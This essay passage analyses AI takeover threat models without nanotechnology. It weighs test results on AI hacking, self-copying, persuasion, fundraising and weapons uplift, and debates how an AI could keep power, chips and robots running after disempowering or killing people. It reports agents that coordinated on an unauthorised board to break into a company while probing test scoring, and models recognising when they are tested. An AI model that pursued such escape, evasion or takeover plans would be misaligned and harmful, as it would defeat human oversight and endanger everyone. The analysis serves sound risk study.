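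The company then sets many copies of Alex to work on research and development, which speeds up until people can no longer follow it. The copies then no longer depend on human approval in the same way, and seizing control might secure more reward, or better serve whatever other goals they picked up in training, than continued obedience would. Thorstad asks for a reason why ordinary training would produce a large conflict of interest instead of a small one, and Cotra offers one, though it depends on her assumptions. She gives the least detail about how the copies would defeat people who resisted. She can be brief there because the copies are by then doing most of the world's research, so her argument relies more than Carlsmith's on AI systems being far ahead of the people trying to stop them.

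## How well AI systems now handle the ordinary means of takeover

Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Ord rely mostly on things that criminals, companies and armies already do, and researchers can test AI systems on these one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models, has done much of the testing. The tests usually measure a single skill, while a takeover would need several in a row, and they usually include nobody trying to stop the AI.

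### Hacking

In the routes that Karnofsky and Ord describe, an AI breaks into other people's computers and keeps using them without the owners noticing. AISI tests the break-in with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

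AISI's test of Mythos Preview was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had a way in, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against good defences.

By May a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a small step towards answering the sceptic who pointed out in 2014 that Stuxnet could wreck centrifuges but not use them, although reaching a factory's controls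 is still much easier than running the factory.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and none takes longer than 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

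AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security, and AISI planted no route through it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

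A typical successful run was cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a run of just over five hours, probably one of the fastest. AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure the range.

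AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, bigger budgets or a human partner could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the range had automated protection but no security staff, and one of the usual Windows defences was off. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

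Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid detection by a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

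An AI planning a takeover would need to avoid detection for a long time, and the evidence of progress is weakest for this skill. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent for finding and exploiting software flaws and from 94 to 100 per cent for simulated network attacks, but only from 51 to 52 per cent for evading detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A comparison of two models doesn't show that evasion has stopped improving, but it does show that models can get better at breaking in without getting much better at hiding.

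The price matters for Ord's scenario, in which the AI captures millions of machines, because at $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy. Haigh also expects open-weight models about as good as Astra to become available during 2027. Anyone could download and run them, so nobody could switch off every copy. But defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

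### Copying itself

To survive being switched off, an AI needs copies somewhere else. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides self-replication into four parts. The AI has to obtain resources such as money and computers, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install a copy on new machines, and keep the copy running for a long time. The models they tested succeeded at many of the components but didn't pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

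AISI reported that the best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is a "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time on each try reaches 50 per cent. Counting ten attempts is reasonable for an escaped AI that can fail without consequences, but much too generous if the first failure alerts a bank or a cloud computing company.

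Models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computers. This seems to conflict with RepliBench, where models were good at using cloud companies' websites, renting machines of the right size and paying in cryptocurrency. The results probably differ because renting a machine is a short task with clear on-screen instructions, while keeping control of it for months means dealing with whatever goes wrong.

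The AI also has to succeed at all four parts. If it succeeded at each one 60 per cent of the time, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all four about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but the people looking for it would also have more chances to find it.

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *SOCK*: a model must make a lasting, working copy of itself that can in turn copy itself on different kinds of computer. They found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty keeping track of earlier information. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that several of the necessary skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself spontaneously.

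All of these results predate Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so they probably understate what current systems can do. Obtaining the weights is largely a hacking problem, and models have improved at hacking faster than AISI expected. Keeping copies running depends more on avoiding detection and coping with the unexpected, and the Zero Energy test measured neither over more than a couple of days.

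### Persuading and recruiting people

Nearly every scenario needs human helpers, if only to mix vials or rent servers. The best measurement of AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in percentage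 points, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

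The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words a reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The result may therefore not carry over to spoken conversation, where people can't take in so many words so quickly. Replies with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and people could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

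These findings fit Christiano's gradual scenario quite well, since AI now argues for a policy more persuasively than professional canvassers, at least in text. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people overseeing it.

The findings are weaker evidence that an AI could recruit accomplices. Agreeing a little more with a policy is very different from renting a building for an AI and lying to the police about it. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A recruiter who stays in touch could renew the effect, but the experiments didn't test this. The persuaders and their targets were also strangers, and the targets were volunteers in paid surveys.

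However, an AI that can hold a million conversations at once might need only the hundred people most willing to help, and we can learn little about them from its effect on the average person. Some of them would need to be paid rather than persuaded. The critic who compared AI leaders unfavourably with Napoleon still has a point, because we can't tell from any of this whether recruits would stay loyal once they understood what they were part of.

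### Making money

An AI could pay for helpers and computers if it had an income. The highly paid work in Karnofsky's argument doesn't clearly provide one, because an AI that works for its developer's customers earns money for the developer. To build a base of its own, it would have to divert some of that money, steal, or secretly run a business.

RepliBench included some tests of making money, and models had some success at persuading simulated people. In the fourth of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI and canvassers from a British fundraising company asked real people to give real money, part of a £1 bonus, to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised 21.3p more per person and the canvassers 6.6p more, so the AI's effect was over three times as large.

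This result has little to do with running a business. At six conversations an hour, the AI would bring in an extra £1.28 an hour, and the canvassers, who received £140 an hour, an extra 40p. The participants were already there and had just received the pound. The same company had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 each, and much of that work was presumably finding people who would stop and listen. When the researchers gave people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeals made a detectable difference.

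An AI would also need somewhere to keep the money, and banks check their customers' identities. Models can handle cryptocurrency payments in tests, which avoids part of this problem, but the tests don't include police searching for the wallet. There is less evidence that AI systems can earn and keep a large sum than there is for any of the other ordinary means. Theft may be easier for current systems, given how well they now break into networks.

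### Weapons knowledge

The most careful measurement so far for biological weapons is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices a sequence of laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the whole sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With numbers this small, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chances of finishing. The result does count against the idea that AI had already made this work easy for anyone who asked.

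The British government gave a different impression two months earlier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the science department (DSIT), announced that AI outperforms PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would have been out of their reach. Those claims and the trial's result can both be true, because help with individual tasks doesn't guarantee that a novice gets through a long series of them, and nearly everyone in the trial failed at some step.

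Researchers run these trials mainly because they worry about human terrorists, but the results also bear on takeover. The novices in the AI group were in much the same position as the person who mixes the vials for Yudkowsky's AI, and they mostly failed even though the AI was trying to help them. This supports the sceptic only up to a point, because an AI with money could hire trained technicians, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Nobody has published a similar trial with the 2026 models.

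The critic's 2022 requirement that the weapon work the first time is harder to meet than anything in the trial. The AI would also need a reason to use the weapon while people still keep its computers running.

### Coordination among copies

Karnofsky's conclusion depends on AI systems cooperating, and in 2025 there was reason to doubt that they could. Raizada and colleagues listed group decision-making among the main obstacles for the models they tested.

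In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents that were supposed to be working separately. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

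This is the best evidence so far that large groups of agents can work together without a person organising them, even when people have tried to keep them apart. People were also slow to understand what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. The 500 or so agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack did not prevent it.

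METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers, so they don't seem to have been seeking power. They also came from one developer, had similar assignments and stood to gain from the same information, whereas Karnofsky's scenario needs cooperation among systems with different jobs, and preferably different developers. Several hundred agents attacking one company for a few days is also a much smaller attack than hundreds of millions attacking everyone.

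Even so, the incident is worrying, because no scruple like Thorstad's objection to robbing a bank stopped hundreds of agents from breaking into a company. They behaved much more like Cotra's Alex than like an agent that wants to rule the world. The incident doesn't test Cotra's further claim that such agents would eventually seize control.

AISI also reported agents taking unsanctioned actions in its own tests, which compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs.

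### The experts' view of losing control

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts defined loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities.

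That judgement came two months before Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, five months before the attack on Hugging Face and ten months before AISI reported on Zero Energy. It is now out of date on hacking and coordination. It holds up better on the rest, because no published result shows an AI staying hidden from a capable security team, keeping copies of itself running outside a test, or holding on to human helpers for months. But the most recent tests of self-copying and weapons used models from 2025, so the lack of such a result is less reassuring there than it would be if researchers had repeated the tests on newer models.

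| Means | Strongest result | What a takeover would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated network in 12 of 12 runs | Getting in from outside and staying hidden from people who are looking |
| Copying itself | Over 60 per cent success on AISI's simplified tests in 2025 | Copies that survive for months on real computers |
| Persuasion | AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in text | Helpers who take serious risks and stay loyal |
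| Money | AI raised over three times as much as canvassers from a £1 bonus | A large income that the AI controls and nobody freezes |
| Weapons knowledge | Mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory | A weapon that works the first time, and a reason to use it |
| Coordination | About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | Cooperation against people among systems with different tasks and developers |

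## Keeping the machines running without people

An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and make the chips. Its computers would soon stop unless something else did that work. This is the strongest objection to taking nanotechnology out of the argument. In a story like Turry's, the self-copying machines that kill the workers also replace them, which ordinary weapons cannot do.

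In an online discussion about microscopic machines held together by covalent bonds, the strong bonds in diamond, some people suggested a pandemic as a more believable example. A defender of the older argument answered that a pandemic can't replace the machines in the argument, because a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running.

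The defender's example of such manufacturing is algae, which are already solar-powered factories about a micron across that copy themselves. An AI that learned to repurpose algae might get them to build enough computing hardware to run on after people had died. Algae show that self-copying factories of that size are possible, but not that anybody could make them produce computers, which is the harder part of the claim.

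Another participant proposed that pandemics could do the killing and conventional robots, under somewhat more intelligent control, could keep the AI running. Someone replied that moderately intelligent control of today's robots could not rebuild a collapsed economy. In a later reply, someone on the same side accepted that a superintelligence could do it with existing robots. This is a large concession, because the AI would then need nanotechnology only if it were not intelligent enough to manage without it. The participant who made the proposal guessed that something like a "GPT-7", together with current robotics projects, might be enough, so an AI might attack long before it could build anything exotic.

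The AI needs human-independent infrastructure, meaning power, chips, factories and repair that keep running without human labour. Writers who leave out nanotechnology disagree about when the AI would need this infrastructure and how it would get it.

### Waiting for people to build the robots

The simplest reply is that the AI waits. An essay from 2023 tells this story at length, in answer to sceptics such as the economist Noah Smith, who had written that no plausible mechanism existed by which language models could end humanity. The essayist thought that stories about protein cocktails and nanoassemblers were probably the wrong answer to Smith, and that drones, cyberattacks, pathogens and robots would be enough. The essayist assumes an AI that is far more capable than people and hostile to them, and then describes how it might win:

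1. The company that built the AI relies on its advice about training and spending, without really understanding it, and keeps it secret to protect the company's lead.
2. The AI breaks into rival laboratories and makes their systems loyal to itself, or strikes a bargain with them.
3. It helps one company to make useful robots. These are very profitable, so many people are in favour of them.
4. Within a few years the United States, China and Russia all use such robots in their economies and armies, perhaps because the AI has stirred up a war that punishes any country that automates slowly.
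5. People monitor all this on screens that show them false information, much as Stuxnet showed Iranian technicians normal readings.
6. The AI attacks only when it no longer needs anybody, and by then it has many ways to do it.

The essayist thinks killing people would be easy but automating the economy would be hard. One commenter replied that people would be quite happy to help automate it, and that the AI could ignore food, films and medicine and automate only what it needed, such as computers, mining, transport and weapons. That would make the job smaller, though computer manufacturing is probably the most difficult of these industries to automate.

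The essayist says the story could take 20 years, and that a slower pace matters only because it gives people more chance to cooperate. That seems to understate the risk to the AI, which has to avoid discovery for all those years while its developers train newer models, any of which might have different goals or report it. Step 2 removes this danger by putting one AI or coalition in charge of every leading laboratory, so the whole story depends on that step.

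Another commenter thought the story conceded too much, because if a hostile AI can do harm only through robot factories, armed drones and laboratories, governments could regulate those and leave the AI itself alone. This would work for as long as people kept control of the machinery. The essayist would answer, as Christiano does, that competition makes people give up that control, which is a claim about politics that facts about robots cannot settle.

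### Capturing one country

Turchin's scenario in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* is quicker. In a world without nanotechnology or very high intelligence, an AI takes power in one country, builds a robot industry there, and then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drone swarms.

The AI could take over the country by advising a human puppet who wins an election, by running an electronic system of government, or by staging a military coup. Turchin doesn't expect anyone to put an AI directly in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who run nuclear forces are very cautious and would fear hackers. The AI would instead gain control of the weapons by taking over the country. It would rule secretly through people, since nobody would welcome its rule.

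Turchin argues that the AI would stop at one country because a method that suits one government may not suit another. A secret adviser might work in North Korea and an elected puppet in the United States, but doing both at once would be hard. While the AI paused to build its industry, other AI systems would also have time to take countries of their own.

The second step, in which robots build more robots, is the weak one. Some of the robots would be humanoid so that they could operate machines designed for people. Turchin calls chip factories the main difficulty and guesses that the work may take around a year. He also says that the industry has to grow to a size comparable with the whole world economy, stay hidden at first, and probably go underground, where it can't use sunlight. These requirements are hard to meet together. A country with one per cent of the world's output would have to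 double its output almost seven times to match the rest, and an underground industry of that size would need an enormous supply of fuel or nuclear power, which other governments could see being bought.

An AI could more easily capture a secretive dictatorship without being noticed, but such a country is unlikely to have advanced chip factories. The countries that do have them also have journalists, intelligence services, foreign customers and engineers who would notice a takeover. Turchin suggests that the AI could delay discovery through hacking and other secret operations abroad, and that taking over more countries might work better than fighting them. If so, his scenario becomes the slower one, in which the AI gains influence everywhere before it attacks anyone.

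### Keeping some people, or all of them

An AI could also keep some people alive to do the work. One participant in the discussion about covalent bonds sometimes told sceptics a story in which an AI releases a disease and controls the only medicine, which suppresses the disease but doesn't cure it. A small group, chosen because they are unlikely to cause trouble, gets the medicine in return for maintaining the AI's computers and building the first parts of a new industry. Another participant imagined an AI finding people willing to betray everyone else, equipping them to do it, and disposing of them later if they posed any threat.

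Both versions assume that a small group would be enough. That may be true for keeping existing computers running, since a data centre needs few people on an ordinary day, but it is much less likely to be true for making replacements. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs over 80,000 people, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most important machines, employs over 40,000. Each also depends on thousands of suppliers. AI could do the office work and direct unskilled people step by step, which might greatly reduce those numbers, but it would then depend on people it had threatened, working in factories where small mistakes ruin the product.

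The remaining reply is that the AI takes control without killing anyone. People keep working at the power stations for wages, or because they rely on AI themselves, so the infrastructure problem disappears. A commenter on the 2023 essay called this "dependence", meaning that people may hesitate to switch off a harmful system because some or all of them benefit from it. Like Carlsmith's argument, this reply is a case for disempowerment, with extinction a possibility for later, once robots can do the work.

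It also assumes that people who know what has happened keep working. Another commenter, who lived in China, thought an AI could defeat a society by cutting off its access to information, because so much of daily life there depends on the internet. A few weeks without a connection would do serious harm. But the engineers who serve the AI's own data centres also need food, payments and telephones, so an AI that cut off access widely would soon harm itself. The threat might still work against one city or one ministry at a time.

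### Starting again from scrap

Waiting does not help an AI that arrives before the robots do. *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, returns to the older scenario of a fast takeoff inside one small team. In the comments, a sceptic and a defender of this scenario agreed to assume no exotic nanotechnology and argued about whether such an AI could survive in a world much like today's.

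The defender thought that a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money within days or weeks, break into nearly every computer system, and then hire, bribe, persuade or threaten people into doing what it wanted. Mostly it would want them to release new diseases and stop anyone from building a rival AI. The AI could rebuild if this brought down the electricity grid, as long as it had at least one chip connected to a solar panel and one remotely operated robot.

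The sceptic replied that robots and solar equipment depend on modern industry and would break down within weeks or months without it, because trade and the supply of parts would stop. If AI systems took over before automating the economy, the sceptic thought they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone.

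The defender then proposed a simpler case in which everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots. The defender asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar panels last for 30 years, and people report that graphics chips last for decades. One robot can repair the other. Each chip and panel they salvage would run another such AI, and there are hundreds of millions of chips in houses and data centres. Students have built a clumsy robot for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal.

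The sceptic answered that the generators would fail and leave the AI without power within two weeks at most. The defender replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid, and that a competent electrical engineer could connect a chip to the panel with car batteries and wire. The sceptic then agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chains from scratch, "albeit painfully and slowly".

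The power supply looks manageable. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 drew about 1.1 kilowatts for every H100 chip's worth of computing, or 27 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place produces about two kilowatt-hours a day, so one chip would need 13 or 14 panels, enough to fill a large roof, and some batteries. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing needed to match a person, that chip could run between one and 20 copies of a human-level AI. An AI that needed thousands of chips to run at all would have a much harder time, and several people in these discussions recognised that they disagreed mainly about how many chips an AI would need.

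Robots and chips are harder. A commenter on Turchin's scenario suspected that each robot built from old car parts would be a little less reliable and precise than the one that made it, so the process would run down. Whether it does depends on how many working replacements each robot makes before it breaks. A thousand robots that each make 1.1 replacements become about 2,600 after ten generations. If they each make 0.9, about 350 remain. Starting with a factory's worth of robots instead of one protects the AI against accidents and gives it time to improve them, but the robots still die out if the number stays below one.

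The AI's chips would also gradually fail. If five per cent failed each year, half would be gone in about 13 years, and if one per cent failed, half would last nearly 70. The AI would have to make new ones before too few were left to do the work. The defender's plan was to build a much simpler chip industry than the human one, which is designed to keep costs down. Today's most advanced factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Drawing the same patterns with a beam of electrons gives finer detail and needs a far simpler machine, but it is so slow that no company would use it for mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these slow machines.

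That is a good answer to the claim that chip-making is impossible without a global economy, but neither side calculated how long it would take. A few robots would have to make the pure silicon, vacuum pumps and precise parts for millions of electron-beam machines while also gathering fuel and repairing one another.

The defender's case also assumes that everyone dies at the start, which the defender said wasn't necessarily realistic. A few thousand angry survivors could do a lot of damage to an AI based on rooftops. Both sides agreed in the end that a takeover was possible, and the sceptic's lasting point was about how long it would take. An AI that can't quickly do without human industry has to gather strength where its chips already are. Its best chance is then to run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that built it, where the company can look for them. Much of the research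 on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI that may be hostile, relies on this.

### Robots, chips and doubling times

The patient AI is waiting for an automated economy, but today's industrial robots still need people to install and maintain them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than the year before. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than half of them in China. Most are arms that weld, lift or assemble in a fixed place, and they can't go out in a storm to repair a power line.

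If the number of robots grows by 9 per cent a year, it doubles every eight years. It would take about ten doublings, or 80 years, to match the world's five billion people of working age, even if one robot could do one person's job. At that rate, an AI won't have infrastructure that runs without people any time soon, so the argument depends on much faster growth.

Chips are the other constraint. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, each of which has about 100,000 parts and ships in about 40 freight containers. A war or a strike in a handful of places could stop the supply of new AI chips today. This fragility is some protection against an AI that acts early, but it also gives governments a reason to pay for more factories in more countries. They are already doing so for reasons unrelated to takeover, and the new factories would make the supply harder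 to stop.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that growth could become much faster, and they expect three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and with current physical technology, factories that build robots and more factories could double about once a year. Eventually there might be nanotechnology that copies itself in days or weeks.

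For an AI without nanotechnology, the middle stage, when robots multiply, matters most. If robots doubled every year from today's number, they would match the human workforce in about ten years. That would give society little time to adapt, but it is a long time for an AI to keep a takeover plan secret. Many people would see the factories being built, and nearly all of them would presumably be pleased until something went wrong. The stage at which AI directs human workers also matters, because it gives AI systems authority over the physical world before there are many robots.

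*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) describes a still faster estimate by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. An AI would lack plentiful robots just after an early attack, so his result applies to an economy that has already automated. The result also depends on the kind of panel. Much of the energy used to make an ordinary solar panel goes into its glass, as a commenter on such calculations pointed out, and thin-film panels would take less time to generate the energy used to make them.

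People often cite living things as evidence that fast doubling is possible, since fruit fly populations can double in days. Denain and Ho consider this weak evidence about machines. One reason, given by the same commenter, is that most organisms eat other organisms, so they start from complicated molecules that something else has already made. The equivalent for a robot would be a landscape strewn with parts from a dead civilisation. The defender's scrap-collecting AI would be in roughly that position, which suggests that it could grow quickly at first and then slow down sharply once it had to make its own parts from ore.

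Denain and Ho complain more broadly that writers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have barely considered how difficult particular technologies are to build. They propose that researchers pick a technology, assume a number of AI workers and a level of ability, and estimate how long those workers would take to build it. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could do it in a few years, then cleverer ones could too. Nobody has published such an estimate for the smallest industry that could maintain its own chips, robots and power supply, so the sceptic's 300 years and Turchin's one year are both guesses.

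They also quote Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Her 2022 argument for takeover did not rely on nanotechnology. She and the defenders of the older story may therefore expect similar futures and disagree only about whether nanotechnology comes before or after people lose control. In another discussion, a critic of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology claims thought AI systems were more likely to develop it after a takeover than before one, partly because building the laboratories alone could take more than a year.

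### Three stories from 2025

Three detailed takeover stories appeared in 2025, and each had to explain how the machines would keep running without human workers. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, which has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control, and in the other, the companies and countries keep racing. Yudkowsky and Soares included a story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writers offer all three as illustrations and don't claim that events would follow them closely.

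| Story | Who keeps the machines running | What decides the contest | Does an exotic technology return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Human helpers whom the AI protects and directs, then robots | A war between the United States and China that the AI provokes, followed by engineered organisms | Partly: the organisms are a kind that nobody has yet made |
| *AI 2027*, racing ending | Robots that both governments allowed AI to build | AI systems gain the trust of both governments and secretly work together | No, but the robot economy grows extremely fast |
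| Yudkowsky and Soares | People who need the AI's medical help, then robots | An engineered disease that makes humanity depend on the AI | Yes, molecular machines, after people have already lost |

The infrastructure objection has the least force against *AI 2027*. American and Chinese leaders set up special economic zones where AI systems build factories and robots, because each side fears that the other will get ahead. The two countries' systems then arrange a treaty and a jointly designed successor, which is loyal to neither country. By the time the successor kills people with biological weapons in 2030, its economy no longer needs them, and drones kill the survivors. The story is probably more open to doubt on its speed, since the robots fill the zones and spread across the oceans in about two years, or on its assumption that hundreds of officials on two rival sides would all fail to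 notice a problem.

Clymer's AI takes more risks. It attacks while people still run nearly everything, and must then rely on the recruits and equipment it has collected at hidden sites. The weakness of this reply, in which the AI keeps a compliant workforce, is that a few thousand people have to support the AI until there are enough robots, while the remains of armies are still looking for it. The war helps explain why nobody stops the AI, because each government blames the other. The AI leaves a small number of people alive at the end.

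The story by Yudkowsky and Soares is the most interesting of the three on this question, because Yudkowsky had told the nanotechnology version for so long. In it, an escaped AI releases a virus that seems mild and later causes cancers. People turn to AI for treatments, give it more computing power to find them, and build robots to replace workers who are ill or dead. The disease makes people more useful to the AI by making them depend on it. This resembles the older idea of a medicine that holds a disease off, but the AI doesn't need to make threats, because the patients don't know where the disease came from. Molecular machines arrive near the end, when the AI has become far more intelligent and no longer needs people or their robots.

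The takeover in that story could therefore happen without molecular machines. Human extinction would be less certain, since the AI would have to finish automating the economy with ordinary robots. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the takeover depends on molecular machines.

All three stories also rely on people to do the work for a while, knowingly or not. None has an AI rebuild industry from a single robot and a solar panel, even though that is the case on which the defender in the comments finally won agreement.

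### Engineered pathogens

All three stories use disease, so it is reasonable to ask whether they really do without nanotechnology. A virus is tens to hundreds of nanometres across, and a small number can multiply into an enormous one. The defender in the logistics dispute, who wanted an argument free of exotic nanotechnology, added that viruses arguably are nanotechnology.

Unlike Drexler's machines, viruses already exist and copy themselves inside living cells, so nobody has to settle whether they are possible. Someone who rejects Drexler's machines can therefore still accept an argument that uses an engineered pathogen. That argument does depend on biology being predictable enough for an AI to get the result it wants, which brings back part of the old dispute about whether intelligence can replace experiments.

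A commenter on the 2023 essay claimed that any competent virologist could already make something terrible. Another replied that this was a common mistake. Living things behave in unexpected ways, which researchers usually discover only by testing, and sometimes only by testing on a large scale. A change that improves one property often spoils another. Evolution also continues after release and favours whatever spreads best, which may not be what the designer wanted. Someone in a separate discussion similarly argued that building a computer model of biology good enough to replace the laboratory would take superhuman understanding, so the model can't be what gives an AI that understanding.

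Killing everyone is also much harder than killing many people. As people die or hide during a pandemic, the rest meet fewer others, and governments close borders. Even a severe pandemic would leave survivors in remote places. Turchin's scenario, in which the AI kills nearly everyone, therefore adds drones and nuclear weapons, so it also requires an army and a country to base it in.

But a takeover may not need anything close to that. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the disease only has to make people dependent, and in Clymer's it has to break governments already at war. A less deadly pathogen would be enough for either, which makes the biology more believable. It would also leave more people able to resist, so both scenarios need a reason why those people don't.

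A pathogen does nothing to keep the computers running, and it would infect the technicians and lorry drivers the AI depends on. One commenter who thought society was fragile noted how badly the coronavirus pandemic disrupted global production, though the virus killed only a small fraction of the people it infected. An AI that still relied on that production would have to protect the workers it needed, choose a slow disease that let them go on working, or have robots ready before it began. So a pathogen can replace nanotechnology as a weapon in a story that already explains who or what maintains the machines, as *AI 2027* does. Otherwise, it makes the AI's lack of workers a more urgent problem.

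## Why the arguments changed

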